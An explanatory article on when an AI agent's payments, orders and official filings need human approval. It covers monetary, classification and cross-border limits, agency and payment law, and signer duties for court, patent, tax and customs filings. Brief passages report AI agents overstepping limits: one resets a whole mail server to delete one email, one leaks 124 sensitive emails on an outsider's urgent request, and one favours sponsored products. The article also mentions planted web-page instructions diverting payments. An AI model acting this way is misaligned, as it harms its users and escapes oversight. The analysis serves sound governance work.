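# When an AI agent's legal or financial action should need human approval: limits by value, legal class and border

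## What an approval threshold is and what it is for

An approval threshold is a rule that determines which actions of an AI agent need a person's consent before they take effect. Companies now let such agents pay suppliers, place orders and prepare official filings. If a company sets no threshold, the agent's passwords in effect set the limit on what it can do without approval. Organizations have long limited the amount each employee may sign for, and rules for agents draw heavily on that practice, though parts of it suit agents poorly.

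### Terms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as paying or filing, to reach a goal someone has given it. A common example is a program that reads an incoming invoice, matches it to the order and sends the money. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on the definition, and instead describes features that agents commonly share, such as some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) treats an agent's output as economically consequential once it can influence assets, contracts, approvals or accounting entries. By that test, even an agent that only drafts a tax return counts if the person who sends the return relies on the draft.

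Prior approval (human-in-the-loop) means that a person must approve an action before it takes effect, as when a manager signs a purchase order before it goes to the supplier. Later review (human-on-the-loop) means that a person checks the action after it takes effect, as when a manager reads last month's company-card statement. The approval threshold determines which actions need prior approval and which get later review. For example, a family sets a threshold when it lets the children buy groceries with the shared card but makes them ask before buying anything else.

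Three kinds of limit can determine which actions need approval. A monetary limit depends on the amount of a single action. For example, a shop assistant may refund small purchases but must call the manager for large ones. A classification limit depends on the legal or regulatory category of the action, the goods or the information, whatever the amount. A pharmacist needs a doctor's prescription to dispense certain medicines, however little they cost. A cross-border limit applies when a party, payment, good or filing falls under another country's law. An accounts clerk, for instance, may pay any domestic supplier but must ask before paying a foreign one.

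IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement, ranging from a human reviewing every action the agent proposes to the agent running alone, possibly with an audit afterwards. Approval thresholds matter most between these extremes, where the agent works by itself until it reaches a critical step. IMDA's examples of such a step include a payment above a predefined amount.

*Toward a Science of Intent*, a paper on how people hand tasks to agents, gives the idea a formal shape. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that meet four conditions at once. Roughly, the action matches what the person meant, the evidence supports it, the right steps came first, and the institution permits it. Inside the envelope the agent acts, at the boundary it must ask, and outside it must escalate or abstain. Because software often has to infer whether the conditions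 hold, a second version works with probabilities. An action *a* lies inside the envelope if

$$\Pr[\text{all four conditions hold}] \ge \alpha(R(a)),$$

where *R(a)* scores how severe the action is and the required probability α never falls as severity rises. The graver the act, the surer the system has to be. This is a good description of what a threshold ought to do, but a finance department seldom has a trustworthy value for that probability. Limits by amount, class and border are crude stand-ins for it. Their great merit is that a payment system can check them.

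### The signing schedule and the second signature

The monetary limit descends from the signing-authority schedule. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Approval Authority Schedule Policy* (2009) defines such a schedule as the document that settles who has responsibility for buying goods and services at different dollar thresholds. Pepperdine University's *Summary of Execution of Documents Policy* (2024) contains a typical one:

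| Amount of the transaction | Who may authorize it |
|---|---|
| Up to $25,000 | Designated approvers in the university's PeopleSoft software |
| $25,001 to $50,000 | Any one authorized officer |
| $50,001 to $3,000,000 | Any two authorized officers |
| Above that, up to 2% of the gross operating budget | Any two of four top executives, in consultation with the chief financial officer |
| Over 2% of the gross operating budget | The Board of Regents |

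A request that exceeds one person's approval limit goes to someone more senior. Schedules of this sort apply the limit to each item, so someone could avoid it by splitting a large purchase into small ones. The Government of Prince Edward Island forbids splitting a transaction to avoid the next level of signature. Under the same policy, the highest individual payment on a pay list determines who may sign the list. A payroll of several hundred modest salaries therefore needs only the authority that the largest salary would need, however big the total.

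Approval rules for human officials can depend on a payment's legal class as well as its size. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Payments* (2024) requires managers to send a claim against the government to the legal department if they are considering a payment of more than $25,000. They must also do so, whatever the amount, if the claim involves legal proceedings or the payment may be *ex gratia*, meaning that the government makes it without being liable. An *ex gratia* payment above $2,000 then needs approval from the department's deputy head.

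The schedule is paired with a rule that whoever prepares a payment may not release it. Auditors call this segregation of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, describes it in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. Different people should authorize a transaction, process and record it, review it and handle the related assets, so that no individual controls all of its key aspects. GAO acknowledges that two employees who collude can defeat this separation. Where an office has too few people to divide the work, managers have to design another control.

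Software vendors already apply the rule to agents. *Set up two-party approvals*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a system that holds a sensitive action until a designated reviewer decides. Users cannot approve their own requests, and requests lapse after 14 days. By default, the system holds actions such as refunds, outbound payments and currency conversions when they come from a software credential that the customer has tagged as belonging to an agent. An administrator can also set a rule to block an action outright.

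Stripe allows approval rules for agents even on an account with a single human user, because it treats the agent's credential as an independent actor. Formally, that makes two parties, but if the owner tells the agent to make a payment and then approves it, the same person has initiated and approved the payment. The approval can catch the agent's mistakes but doesn't prevent fraud by the owner. A company that lets one agent prepare payments and a second agent release them has a related problem, since a forged invoice that fools the first may well fool the second if both run on the same model.

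### What the old rules take for granted

Both practices developed around subordinates who work slowly, handle few transactions a day and could lose their jobs.

Approval limits written for people also relied on an unwritten limit, the pace at which people work. Pepperdine's schedule caps the size of a transaction, and human pace limits how many transactions one approver can handle in a day. An agent can spend up to its limit repeatedly within minutes. IMDA warns that the speed of agents makes it hard for oversight to detect and stop unauthorized actions before they cause harm. Stripe lets administrators add a condition on the number of requests in a given period, which replaces the limit that human pace used to set.

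An AI agent can also create sub-agents, and if each one inherits the full monetary limit, the group's combined limit grows with their number. At common law, someone who acts for another may not pass that authority on without consent, except for purely ministerial tasks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the reason for this rule may apply with greater force to AI agents, because they can create sub-agents at machine speed and in numbers nobody could review. The paper proposes that the document authorizing the agent specify in advance whether and how far it may delegate.

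GAO also relies on discipline to deter fraud. It says that controls that make detection and prosecution more likely deter would-be fraudsters, and that managers can impose disciplinary action. For software, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, suggest equivalent measures: restricting an agent's permissions, reconfiguring or retraining it, suspending it, or decommissioning it. These are sensible ways to keep an agent from repeating a violation, but no company should count on the prospect of them to prevent the first one. Companies therefore have to rely more on controls that act beforehand.

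The same lawyers distinguish access to a system from authority to use it. An employee with a login to the company's bank portal knows that it doesn't permit them to pay a friend. A company using an agent has to build that distinction into the system, and written instructions are a weak way to do it. IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval through system-level controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a restriction that exists only in its prompt.

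Approval thresholds also assume, less obviously, that the subordinate who earned a higher limit last year is the same one at work today. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, reports a credit-scoring experiment in which a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, just enough to cross the line between approval and refusal. Han concludes that a company should renew an agent's authority whenever the model or the arrangement around it materially changes. Although this is one case from lending, which is a different job from paying invoices, the conclusion seems right for payments too, because vendors update models on their own schedule.

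An approval threshold is easier to enforce on software than on a clerk, who can ignore a signing schedule and hope that nobody looks. An AI agent can't bypass the threshold if its only route to the bank is through a system that holds large payments for approval.

### Four purposes

An invented company imports machine parts and has 200 staff. All figures about it are assumptions. Its AI agent pays about 1,000 supplier invoices a month, places orders with manufacturers, and prepares customs entries and tax returns. The finance director starts with the rule most people would write first, which is that a person must approve every payment above a fixed sum.

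Whether this is a good rule depends on what she wants it to do. *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), lists several jobs a human might have in an automated process, including correcting errors, justifying decisions and being accountable. It criticizes lawmakers who carelessly place a human in the loop, and argues that they should regulate the whole system of human and machine. For a company's payments and filings, four purposes matter most: preventing loss, meeting a legal duty, establishing who is responsible and producing a record.

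The director's rule is best at preventing loss, because it stops a large payment to the wrong account before the money leaves. GAO tells managers to consider such preventive controls first and to add detective controls, which find errors afterwards, where a risk requires them. A detective control limits loss only if the error can be corrected quickly, and IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions. However, the rule doesn't cover the orders the agent places, and an order can commit the importer weeks before any invoice arrives. A reviewer who first sees the purchase at the payment stage may find that the company already owes the money.

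The sum involved is often the wrong test for a legal duty. A customs entry is a declaration to the authorities, and a wrong entry is still wrong when the part is cheap. A tax return is also a declaration, and it can be wrong even if it shows no tax due. The director's rule does not cover either document. She would need a classification limit that sends both to a person at any value, and she would have to find out what that person is legally required to do.

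Responsibility is harder to assign for small payments. Each large payment has a named reviewer, but nobody is named for the small ones unless the importer records who chose the limit and answers for payments below it. Under the University of Toronto's *Delegation of Authority*, a manager can delegate the authority to approve, in writing and to someone with the necessary skill, but cannot delegate the responsibility. Naming a reviewer also means little if that person approves everything. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that where approvals are pro forma, the agent has more autonomy than the policy claims. To test for this, the paper looks at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject requests, and whether they catch deliberately planted wrong proposals.

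An approval records who approved a payment and when, but an auditor may also want to know why the agent proposed it. Han calls the difference between the evidence an auditor needs and the evidence the company kept the "verifiability gap". Without that evidence, in his view, approval becomes a performance. The importer can keep the invoice, the matching order, the model version and the steps the agent took for every payment, large or small, without delaying any of them. A threshold is a poor tool for this purpose because it produces records only for the payments a person already reviews.

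The director does better to keep the monetary limit for payments, set a separate limit for orders, send filings to a person based on their class, name someone who answers for the small payments, and log everything. Lowering the payment limit to zero would give every payment a preventive check, a named person responsible and a log entry. But her reviewer would face about a thousand requests a month, nearly all of them in order, and IMDA expects such continuous approval to cause alert fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes. The log would show more approvals, but the protection against loss would get worse.

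Outsiders cannot see any of these rules. A manufacturer that receives an order from the agent has never seen the importer's schedule. Whether the importer must honour an order that no reviewer approved depends on the law about principals, the people or companies on whose behalf others act.

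## Establish who is bound when an agent pays or contracts

An AI agent owns nothing and cannot be a party to a contract, so a manufacturer that is owed money will not sue it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US common law that courts widely follow, reserves the roles of principal and agent for persons who can hold rights and owe duties. It treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and a malfunction that nobody foresaw has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other tool. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add that legal agency begins with consent from both sides, which software cannot give.

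The law connects an agent's order or payment to a person through attribution, the rule that treats an act done through software as that person's own.

### Whose act it is

The main US rules on contracts made by "electronic agents" are a quarter of a century old. Under the E-SIGN Act of 2000 (the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*), nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reads the clause as leaving courts room to decide.

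State law has more detail. Every state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record without review by an individual. An AI purchasing agent fits that definition easily. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comment, that includes acts of the person's electronic agent. One of the comment's examples is a computer that issues a purchase order when stock information falls within set parameters, which is close to what the importer's agent does.

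UETA's drafters assumed that an electronic agent could act only within its preset programming. They also foresaw that AI might one day produce agents that learn and write their own instructions, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. A company could therefore argue that an order nobody could have predicted was not its act, but this argument looks weak because the drafters' introductory note states that machines bind the people who use them whether or not a human reviewed the transaction, and the Restatement gives no relief for surprising malfunctions.

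Under Ohio's version of the Act, which the legal research site Trellis reproduces, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. A company therefore cannot escape a contract just because it skipped its own approval step.

But UETA applies only where both parties have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. Context and other law determine the effect of an attributed record, so attributing the order to the importer under UETA does not by itself establish that the importer owes the price.

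UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* in July 2024 for international contracts that involve automation, including AI and deals between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the text, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), without a vote that December. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone is not grounds for denying attribution. Under Article 8, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

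In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The decision binds no other court, and the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement on which someone relied. It supports holding a company to what its software tells customers, but is less useful for deciding whether the company is bound by orders the software places.

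### Mistakes

A person who mistypes an order on a seller's automated system gets more protection than a company whose own agent makes the mistake. Under UETA, an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the result if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. To do so, the individual must report the error promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. The parties cannot contract out of this rule. The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* reproduces it almost word for word.

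That rule could work against the importer. If a supplier's salesperson types $450 instead of $4,500 while dealing with the importer's agent, the supplier may be able to withdraw unless the agent asked for confirmation. The official comment suggests a confirmation screen, or a return message that the individual must accept. If the importer's agent makes the error, UETA calls it a system error and leaves it to the general law of mistake, unless the parties have agreed on a security procedure.

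Such a procedure can be as simple as a telephone call. Suppose the importer and a supplier agree that the supplier will call to confirm every order above $10,000. If the supplier ships without calling, and a call would have exposed an error, the importer can avoid the order, provided it followed the procedure itself. The rule covers machine errors as well as human ones, but it applies to changes and errors in transmission between the parties, such as an order for 1,000 parts when the buyer meant 100. If the agent selected an order and sent it exactly as planned, a court might not treat the order as such an error.

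Under the general law of mistake, the outcome usually depends on what the other side knew, a test that is awkward to apply when both sides are programs. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices, and B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, arguing that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 must have known it.

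The majority held that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer who wrote B2C2's software. He had included the extreme price as a fallback for when market data ran short, but he had not known or believed that a buyer would trade at that price by mistake. Quoine had therefore breached its contract. Lord Mance dissented, saying the court should have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

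The majority's test suited software that always gives the same output for the same input. An AI agent may settle on a price that no programmer considered, so asking what the programmer had in mind would often reveal nothing. A court would probably look next at the people who deployed the agent and set its limits. This is a guess, but the possibility gives a company good reason to record why it chose each limit.

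### An order for $45,000

Suppose the importer allows its agent to place orders of up to $10,000, and the agent orders $45,000 of bearings without a reviewer's approval. Baker McKenzie notes that few US decisions refer explicitly to AI agents, so a court would have to reason from the rules for human agents or from ordinary contract law.

Actual authority is the power that the principal has given the agent, including whatever the agent can reasonably take the instructions to imply. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose employer says only that an urgent document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has implied authority to choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, because the employer left the method open. The importer did not leave the price open, so its agent had no actual authority for a $45,000 order.

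Apparent authority depends on what the principal led the other side to believe. If an importer's words or conduct gave a manufacturer reason to think that the importer's agent could place an order, the importer must honour that order, regardless of its internal instructions.

If the manufacturer didn't know of the limit, it will probably win. The importer introduced the agent as its purchasing system, gave it a company account and paid for its earlier orders. A limit that nobody outside the company can see doesn't make it unreasonable for the manufacturer to believe the agent had authority. The importer has a stronger case if the order was plainly unusual. A seller that had never received an order above $3,000 from this customer, and was now asked to ship to an unfamiliar address, would have good reason to check first.

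Treating the agent as a mere tool gives much the same result, because under contract law an order generally means what a reasonable seller would have understood it to mean. An importer that cannot avoid the contract can still refuse the bearings, but it must then compensate the seller for its loss. That loss may be small for standard parts that the seller can resell, and close to the full price for custom ones.

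The result changes if the seller could read the limit in a mandate, a recorded instruction that states what the agent may do, up to what amount, with whom and until when. A seller that has read "$10,000 per order" cannot reasonably believe that the agent may spend $45,000, so the importer is not bound. The same should hold if the mandate arrived with the order and the seller's staff ignored it. The importer has a much weaker argument if the mandate was on a web page the seller had no reason to visit. UNCITRAL's Article 8 also favors the importer when the seller holds the mandate, because the seller should then have known that the importer did not expect such an order.

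Desai and Riedl point out that software can require the other side to learn who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends, whereas the law of human agency relies on agents to behave well. This is a reason to send the mandate with every order. However, a seller that knows the limit is $10,000 may be less inclined to quote $7,000.

Even if the seller can see the mandate, the importer can end up owing more than its limit in two ways. If the importer keeps the bearings and uses them, it ratifies the order, meaning it accepts the order as its own after the fact. And if the agent places five orders of $9,000, each is within the limit, so the importer owes the full $45,000 unless the mandate also caps the total and the seller can tell that the agent has reached the cap.

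When a company disowns an order, the seller can usually sue the employee who wrongly claimed authority to place it. An AI agent has no money to pay damages, so if an agent placed the order, the loss falls on the buyer, the seller or the software supplier.

### Payments

A disputed payment also involves a bank, and payment law has its own tests for whether the customer or the bank bears the loss. In the US, the rules depend mainly on whether the payer is a consumer and on the payment method. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, which the government is reforming, cover both consumers and businesses.

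| Rules | Payments covered | When the payment counts as the payer's | Payer's loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation E | Electronic transfers from consumer accounts | The consumer made it, or gave the person who made it access to the account | Up to $50 if the consumer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 after that; possibly more if the consumer fails to report transfers within 60 days of a statement |
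| US Regulation Z | Credit cards | The user had actual, implied or apparent authority | Up to $50, though a business with ten or more employee cards can agree to other terms |
| Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Wires and similar bank transfers, mostly by businesses | The customer authorized it, agency law binds the customer, or it passed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure | Normally nothing; the bank must refund it |
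| UK Payment Services Regulations 2017 | Most electronic payments | The payer consented in the agreed form | Usually up to £35, and everything if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |

These rules give little help to a payer whose agent makes a bad payment. Under the official commentary to Regulation E, a consumer who gives someone access to an account is fully liable when that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A consumer might let a shopping agent use a debit card for groceries and find that it has bought a television. The consumer is liable if the company running the agent counts as the person with access, and also if the agent is only a tool, because the consumer then made the transfer. The case is harder when a criminal diverts the agent's payment by planting instructions on a web page. The commentary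 treats a transfer as unauthorized when a thief obtained the card or password by fraud, but this criminal may never have held either.

The importer pays its suppliers by bank transfer, so Article 4A matters most to it in the United States. If the agent pays a forged invoice for $8,000, the bank owes nothing, because the agent had permission to pay invoices of that size, it used the correct credentials, and the transfer passed the bank's security checks. If a criminal sends the payment order instead, the importer can recover the money by proving that the breach did not come through a person it had entrusted with payments or a source it controlled. That will be difficult if the criminal took the password from the agent's files.

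Under Article 4A, a customer can give its bank a written instruction not to accept payment orders above a certain amount, or to accept orders only for listed recipients. A bank that ignores the instruction cannot rely on its security procedure to make the customer pay. The instruction turns the customer's private limit into one the bank must respect, as a mandate does with a seller. It is probably the cheapest protection in this area of law for the finance director to use.

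A business too large to count as a micro-enterprise can agree with its bank to drop several of the protections that make the UK regulations look more generous. These include the £35 ceiling and the bank's burden of proving that the customer authorised the payment. With 200 staff, the importer is too large, so it should read its bank contract before relying on either protection.

### What a reviewer's approval does to the loss

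Prior approval may stop a bad payment, but if the reviewer approves it, the approval usually worsens the company's legal position. Suppose a criminal steals the agent's credentials and tries to send £20,000 from the importer's UK account. Without a reviewer, the importer can say that it never consented, and the bank may have to refund the money. If the bank's app asks the finance director to confirm the payment and a convincing invoice persuades her, the importer has consented, and the payment is authorised even though it was obtained by deception. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of such frauds up to £85,000, but only consumers, micro-enterprises and charities qualify.

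The UK Supreme Court was similarly strict about a customer's own instruction in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). Fraudsters had persuaded Mrs Philipp to send £700,000 abroad. The court held that the bank had no duty to question a clear instruction that she had given herself.

The finance director who approves the $45,000 purchase likewise gives the agent the actual authority it lacked, so the importer can no longer argue about what the seller knew. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on agency law and AI, warns that AI providers can exploit this effect by making users approve an agent's actions after the fact and then presenting a harmful result as the user's own decision.

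This is a reason to avoid asking for approvals that the reviewer cannot properly consider, not to drop approvals altogether. If the reviewer approves a payment from a screen that shows too little to judge it, the company may lose its best argument for getting the money back.

### Claims against the deployer and the developer

The importer, as the deployer, is responsible to the seller and may want to recover its loss from the agent's developer. Neither can argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, because a California statute enacted in 2025 bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system, according to Baker McKenzie. A defendant can still bring evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the claimant's share of the fault.

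The statute removes an excuse but doesn't create a new claim, so the importer would still need grounds for suing the developer. In US tort law, a business that loses only money because a product worked badly must usually rely on its contract, which tends to favour the developer. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that providers often use their terms of service to require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap their liability.

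An importer whose agent overspends cannot recover the loss under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive and has to rely on its contract or on national law. The directive, which will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers damage to property, the destruction or corruption of data, death, and injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health. However, its recitals list pure economic loss among the kinds of damage that do not trigger liability. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and the directive excludes property and data used for professional purposes.

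A deployer can also face claims from the operators of websites its agent visits. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an AI browser agent that had used customers' accounts on its site. At a preliminary stage, the district court rejected the argument that the agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to enter the site. The court's order against the agent is on hold pending an appeal. If the appeal court upholds this reasoning, an importer's consent will not be enough for its agent to buy through a platform that forbids such agents.

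### The dispute over agency law

Scholars disagree about how much agency law should guide the treatment of AI agents, but their positions are closer than they first appear. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues list Noam Kolt and Desai and Riedl among the writers who draw on agency law. But Desai and Riedl call it a mistake to equate a software agent with a human one, and they use agency law "only by analogy", to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet. They also cite Kolt's conclusion in *Governing AI Agents* that the mechanisms of agency law have no simple equivalents for AI.

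The critics have three main objections. First, in agency law one principal directs one agent, whereas the model's trainer, its host, the application developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. Second, Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience that human agents owe. Third, the threat of liability or discipline cannot deter software.

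Their evidence on the second objection is worrying for anyone who lets an agent buy things. They cite a study of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They also report that one agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after an outsider described the request as urgent, and that another reset an entire mail server to delete one email. These failures show that an agent can act against its user with no motive to do so, though they do not show how often a well-built purchasing agent would go wrong.

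Desai and Riedl would answer the third objection with engineering, since fear of punishment matters less if the software cannot perform the forbidden act. An agent that buys online depends on the seller's system and usually reaches it through an API, an interface that accepts only certain requests from other programs. The businesses on either side can check identity and payment there. Desai and Riedl also propose building the duty of loyalty, which they find missing from computer science, into the training that shapes a model's behaviour.

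This answer works well for a spending limit, because a computer can compare $45,000 with $10,000, but less well for loyalty. If the importer's agent buys parts for $9,000 from a sponsored supplier when another supplier charges $7,000, the order passes every check and the importer has to pay. A human buyer who had taken a secret commission would have to hand it over to the importer, but the agent has received nothing. Whether the agent's provider owes the importer anything depends mostly on its contract with the importer.

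The objections are much weaker on the question of who is bound to the seller. They concern what an agent owes its principal, while apparent authority depends on the principal's conduct and the seller's reasonable belief. Neither requires the agent to have a mind or to fear a lawsuit. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the critics' argument, describes protecting third parties as a major and often overlooked goal of agency law. Desai and Riedl fault Kolt for leaving third parties out. A court that accepted all the critics' points could still make the importer honour the $45,000 order.

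The dispute matters more in deciding who repays the importer afterwards. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that if anyone is the user's legal agent, it must be the service provider, with full responsibility for what the software does. Cheong and colleagues now favour statutes that divide duties among the companies involved. They would back these with strict liability for certain harms and with rules that make the company holding the evidence prove its case. Unless a legislature adopts such measures for financial losses, the importer should assume it may have to pay for any order its agent is technically able to place.

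## Establish who answers for an agent's official filing

Unlike an order, which is a promise to pay, a filing is a company's statement to a court or an authority that something is true, and somebody has to vouch for it. The attribution rules that bind a company to its agent's orders generally make the agent's filings the company's own too. The law of filings adds duties for whoever signs and penalties for carelessness.

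Up to three parties may have to answer for a wrong filing. The filer is the company or person named on it. The signer, often a lawyer, an accountant or a customs broker, certifies that it is correct. The supplier sells the software that drafted it. An authority can usually pursue the filer for unpaid tax or duty, and the signer for certifying the filing without checking it. It has little power over the supplier, who made no statement to it, unless the supplier did work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. The supplier answers mainly to its customer, under their contract.

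### Court papers

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one attorney of record must sign each paper in a US federal civil case in the attorney's own name, and a party without a lawyer must sign personally (Counsel Stack, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*). A company can't appear in federal court without a lawyer, so a lawyer must always sign for the importer. By signing, the lawyer certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the paper has no improper purpose and that its arguments have a basis in law, according to Florida Justice's summary of the rule, *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*.

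Under the companion Rule 5, a paper filed through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed if the lawyer authorized the filing and the lawyer's name is in the signature block. An assistant, or in principle an AI agent, could therefore upload the paper, but the lawyer cannot delegate the inquiry. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You’re Out* (2026) describes a New York case in which a lawyer let others use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorized. The court held that he had abdicated duties he could not delegate. One brief contained a chatbot's remark introducing a "more coherent version of the text", but the court treated the AI drafting as evidence of the abdication rather than as the offence. A company does something similar when it gives an agent an employee's filing password.

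Rule 11 doesn't allow a court to fine a represented client for its lawyer's bad legal arguments, but the client can still lose the case because of them. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawsuit, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Two more of his filings contained false citations, including his answer to the court's demand for an explanation. In February 2026, the judge found bad faith and entered default judgment against his client. In October, she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs, which the lawyer must pay personally. She held that, even on his own account, he had broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he had not read, though she did not object to the use of AI itself.

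These cases are now common. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the researcher Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented content, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. In June, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) had reported 1,600 cases from 35 countries. Part of the growth may come from better reporting. The list also can't show how often lawyers make this mistake, because it depends on contributors and includes people who represented themselves.

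The output of a specialist research tool still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal tools that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better. The library also reports that one state changed its court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist.

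### Patent filings

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) takes its certification from Rule 11 but is stricter about signatures. Under the USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Based Tools in Practice* (2024), the named signer must personally enter the signature on nearly every paper. Neither a secretary nor an AI tool may enter it, even on the signer's instructions. The guidance has no legal force of its own, but it restates binding rules.

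An AI system can't obtain an account on the office's filing systems, because each account holder must personally accept the terms of use. A patent lawyer can't sponsor an AI system as support staff either. A tool may fill in forms and help with uploading, but its user must make sure it doesn't open or submit anything the user has no right to.

The signer also has to review the contents. The USPTO states that "simply relying on the accuracy of an AI tool is not a reasonable inquiry". This requirement is strictest for the form on which applicants list earlier inventions and publications that may affect a patent. An AI tool can compile hundreds of entries in minutes, but whoever signs the form certifies that they reviewed every item on it, so the tool saves only search time.

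Patent applicants have no general duty to disclose AI use unless the patent office asks or the use matters to whether the invention is patentable. If a filing breaks the rules, the office can strike it, refer the lawyer for discipline or end the proceedings. A knowingly false statement can be a crime.

### Tax returns and company accounts

The Internal Revenue Code requires a corporation's president, vice-president, treasurer, chief accounting officer or another authorized officer to sign its income tax return under penalties of perjury. At the importer, the finance director would sign.

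When a corporation files electronically through a tax firm, the officer need not enter the signature herself. She can instead sign Form 8879-CORP, the e-file signature authorization, declaring that she has examined the return and that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. The form lets her authorize the firm to enter a PIN as her signature, but the firm must have the signed form before it sends the return. Software could therefore enter the PIN, but only after a person has declared that she examined the return.

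A paid tax return preparer has separate duties to sign the return and give an identification number, and faces penalties for understating the tax by taking an unreasonable position. The Code defines a preparer as a person who prepares all or a substantial part of a return for compensation, or who employs others to do so. The definition excludes employees who prepare their employer's return and people who provide only typing, copying or other mechanical help.

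An AI agent is not a person, so it cannot be a preparer. If the importer's staff use the agent to prepare the company's return, there may be no preparer, and the company and its signing officer answer for the return. The supplier's position is less clear. Software that decides whether an expense is deductible does more than mechanical work, but the supplier can argue that the importer ran the program and adopted its answer.

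Taxpayers who blame their software have had little success. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court upheld a negligence penalty against a man who blamed his tax program, reasoning that such a program is only as good as the information the user enters. This reasoning applies less well when an agent gathers the figures itself, but the officer would still find it hard to blame the agent, because she has declared that she examined the return.

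A similar rule applies to company accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must certify each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. SEC rules forbid anyone else to sign the certification for them under a power of attorney. An officer who knowingly certifies a non-compliant report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty if they did so willfully. An agent that prepares ledger entries becomes part of the controls these officers answer for. The Act's certification rules don't apply to the importer if it is privately owned and files no such reports.

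### Customs entries

A customs entry declares what the goods are, their value and the duty owed on them. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* makes the "importer of record" responsible for the entry. This is usually the owner or buyer of the goods, or a licensed customs broker they designate. The importer of record must use reasonable care, and may act in person or through an agent it has authorized in writing. An "agent" here is a person or firm, so authorizing software in writing would have no legal effect.

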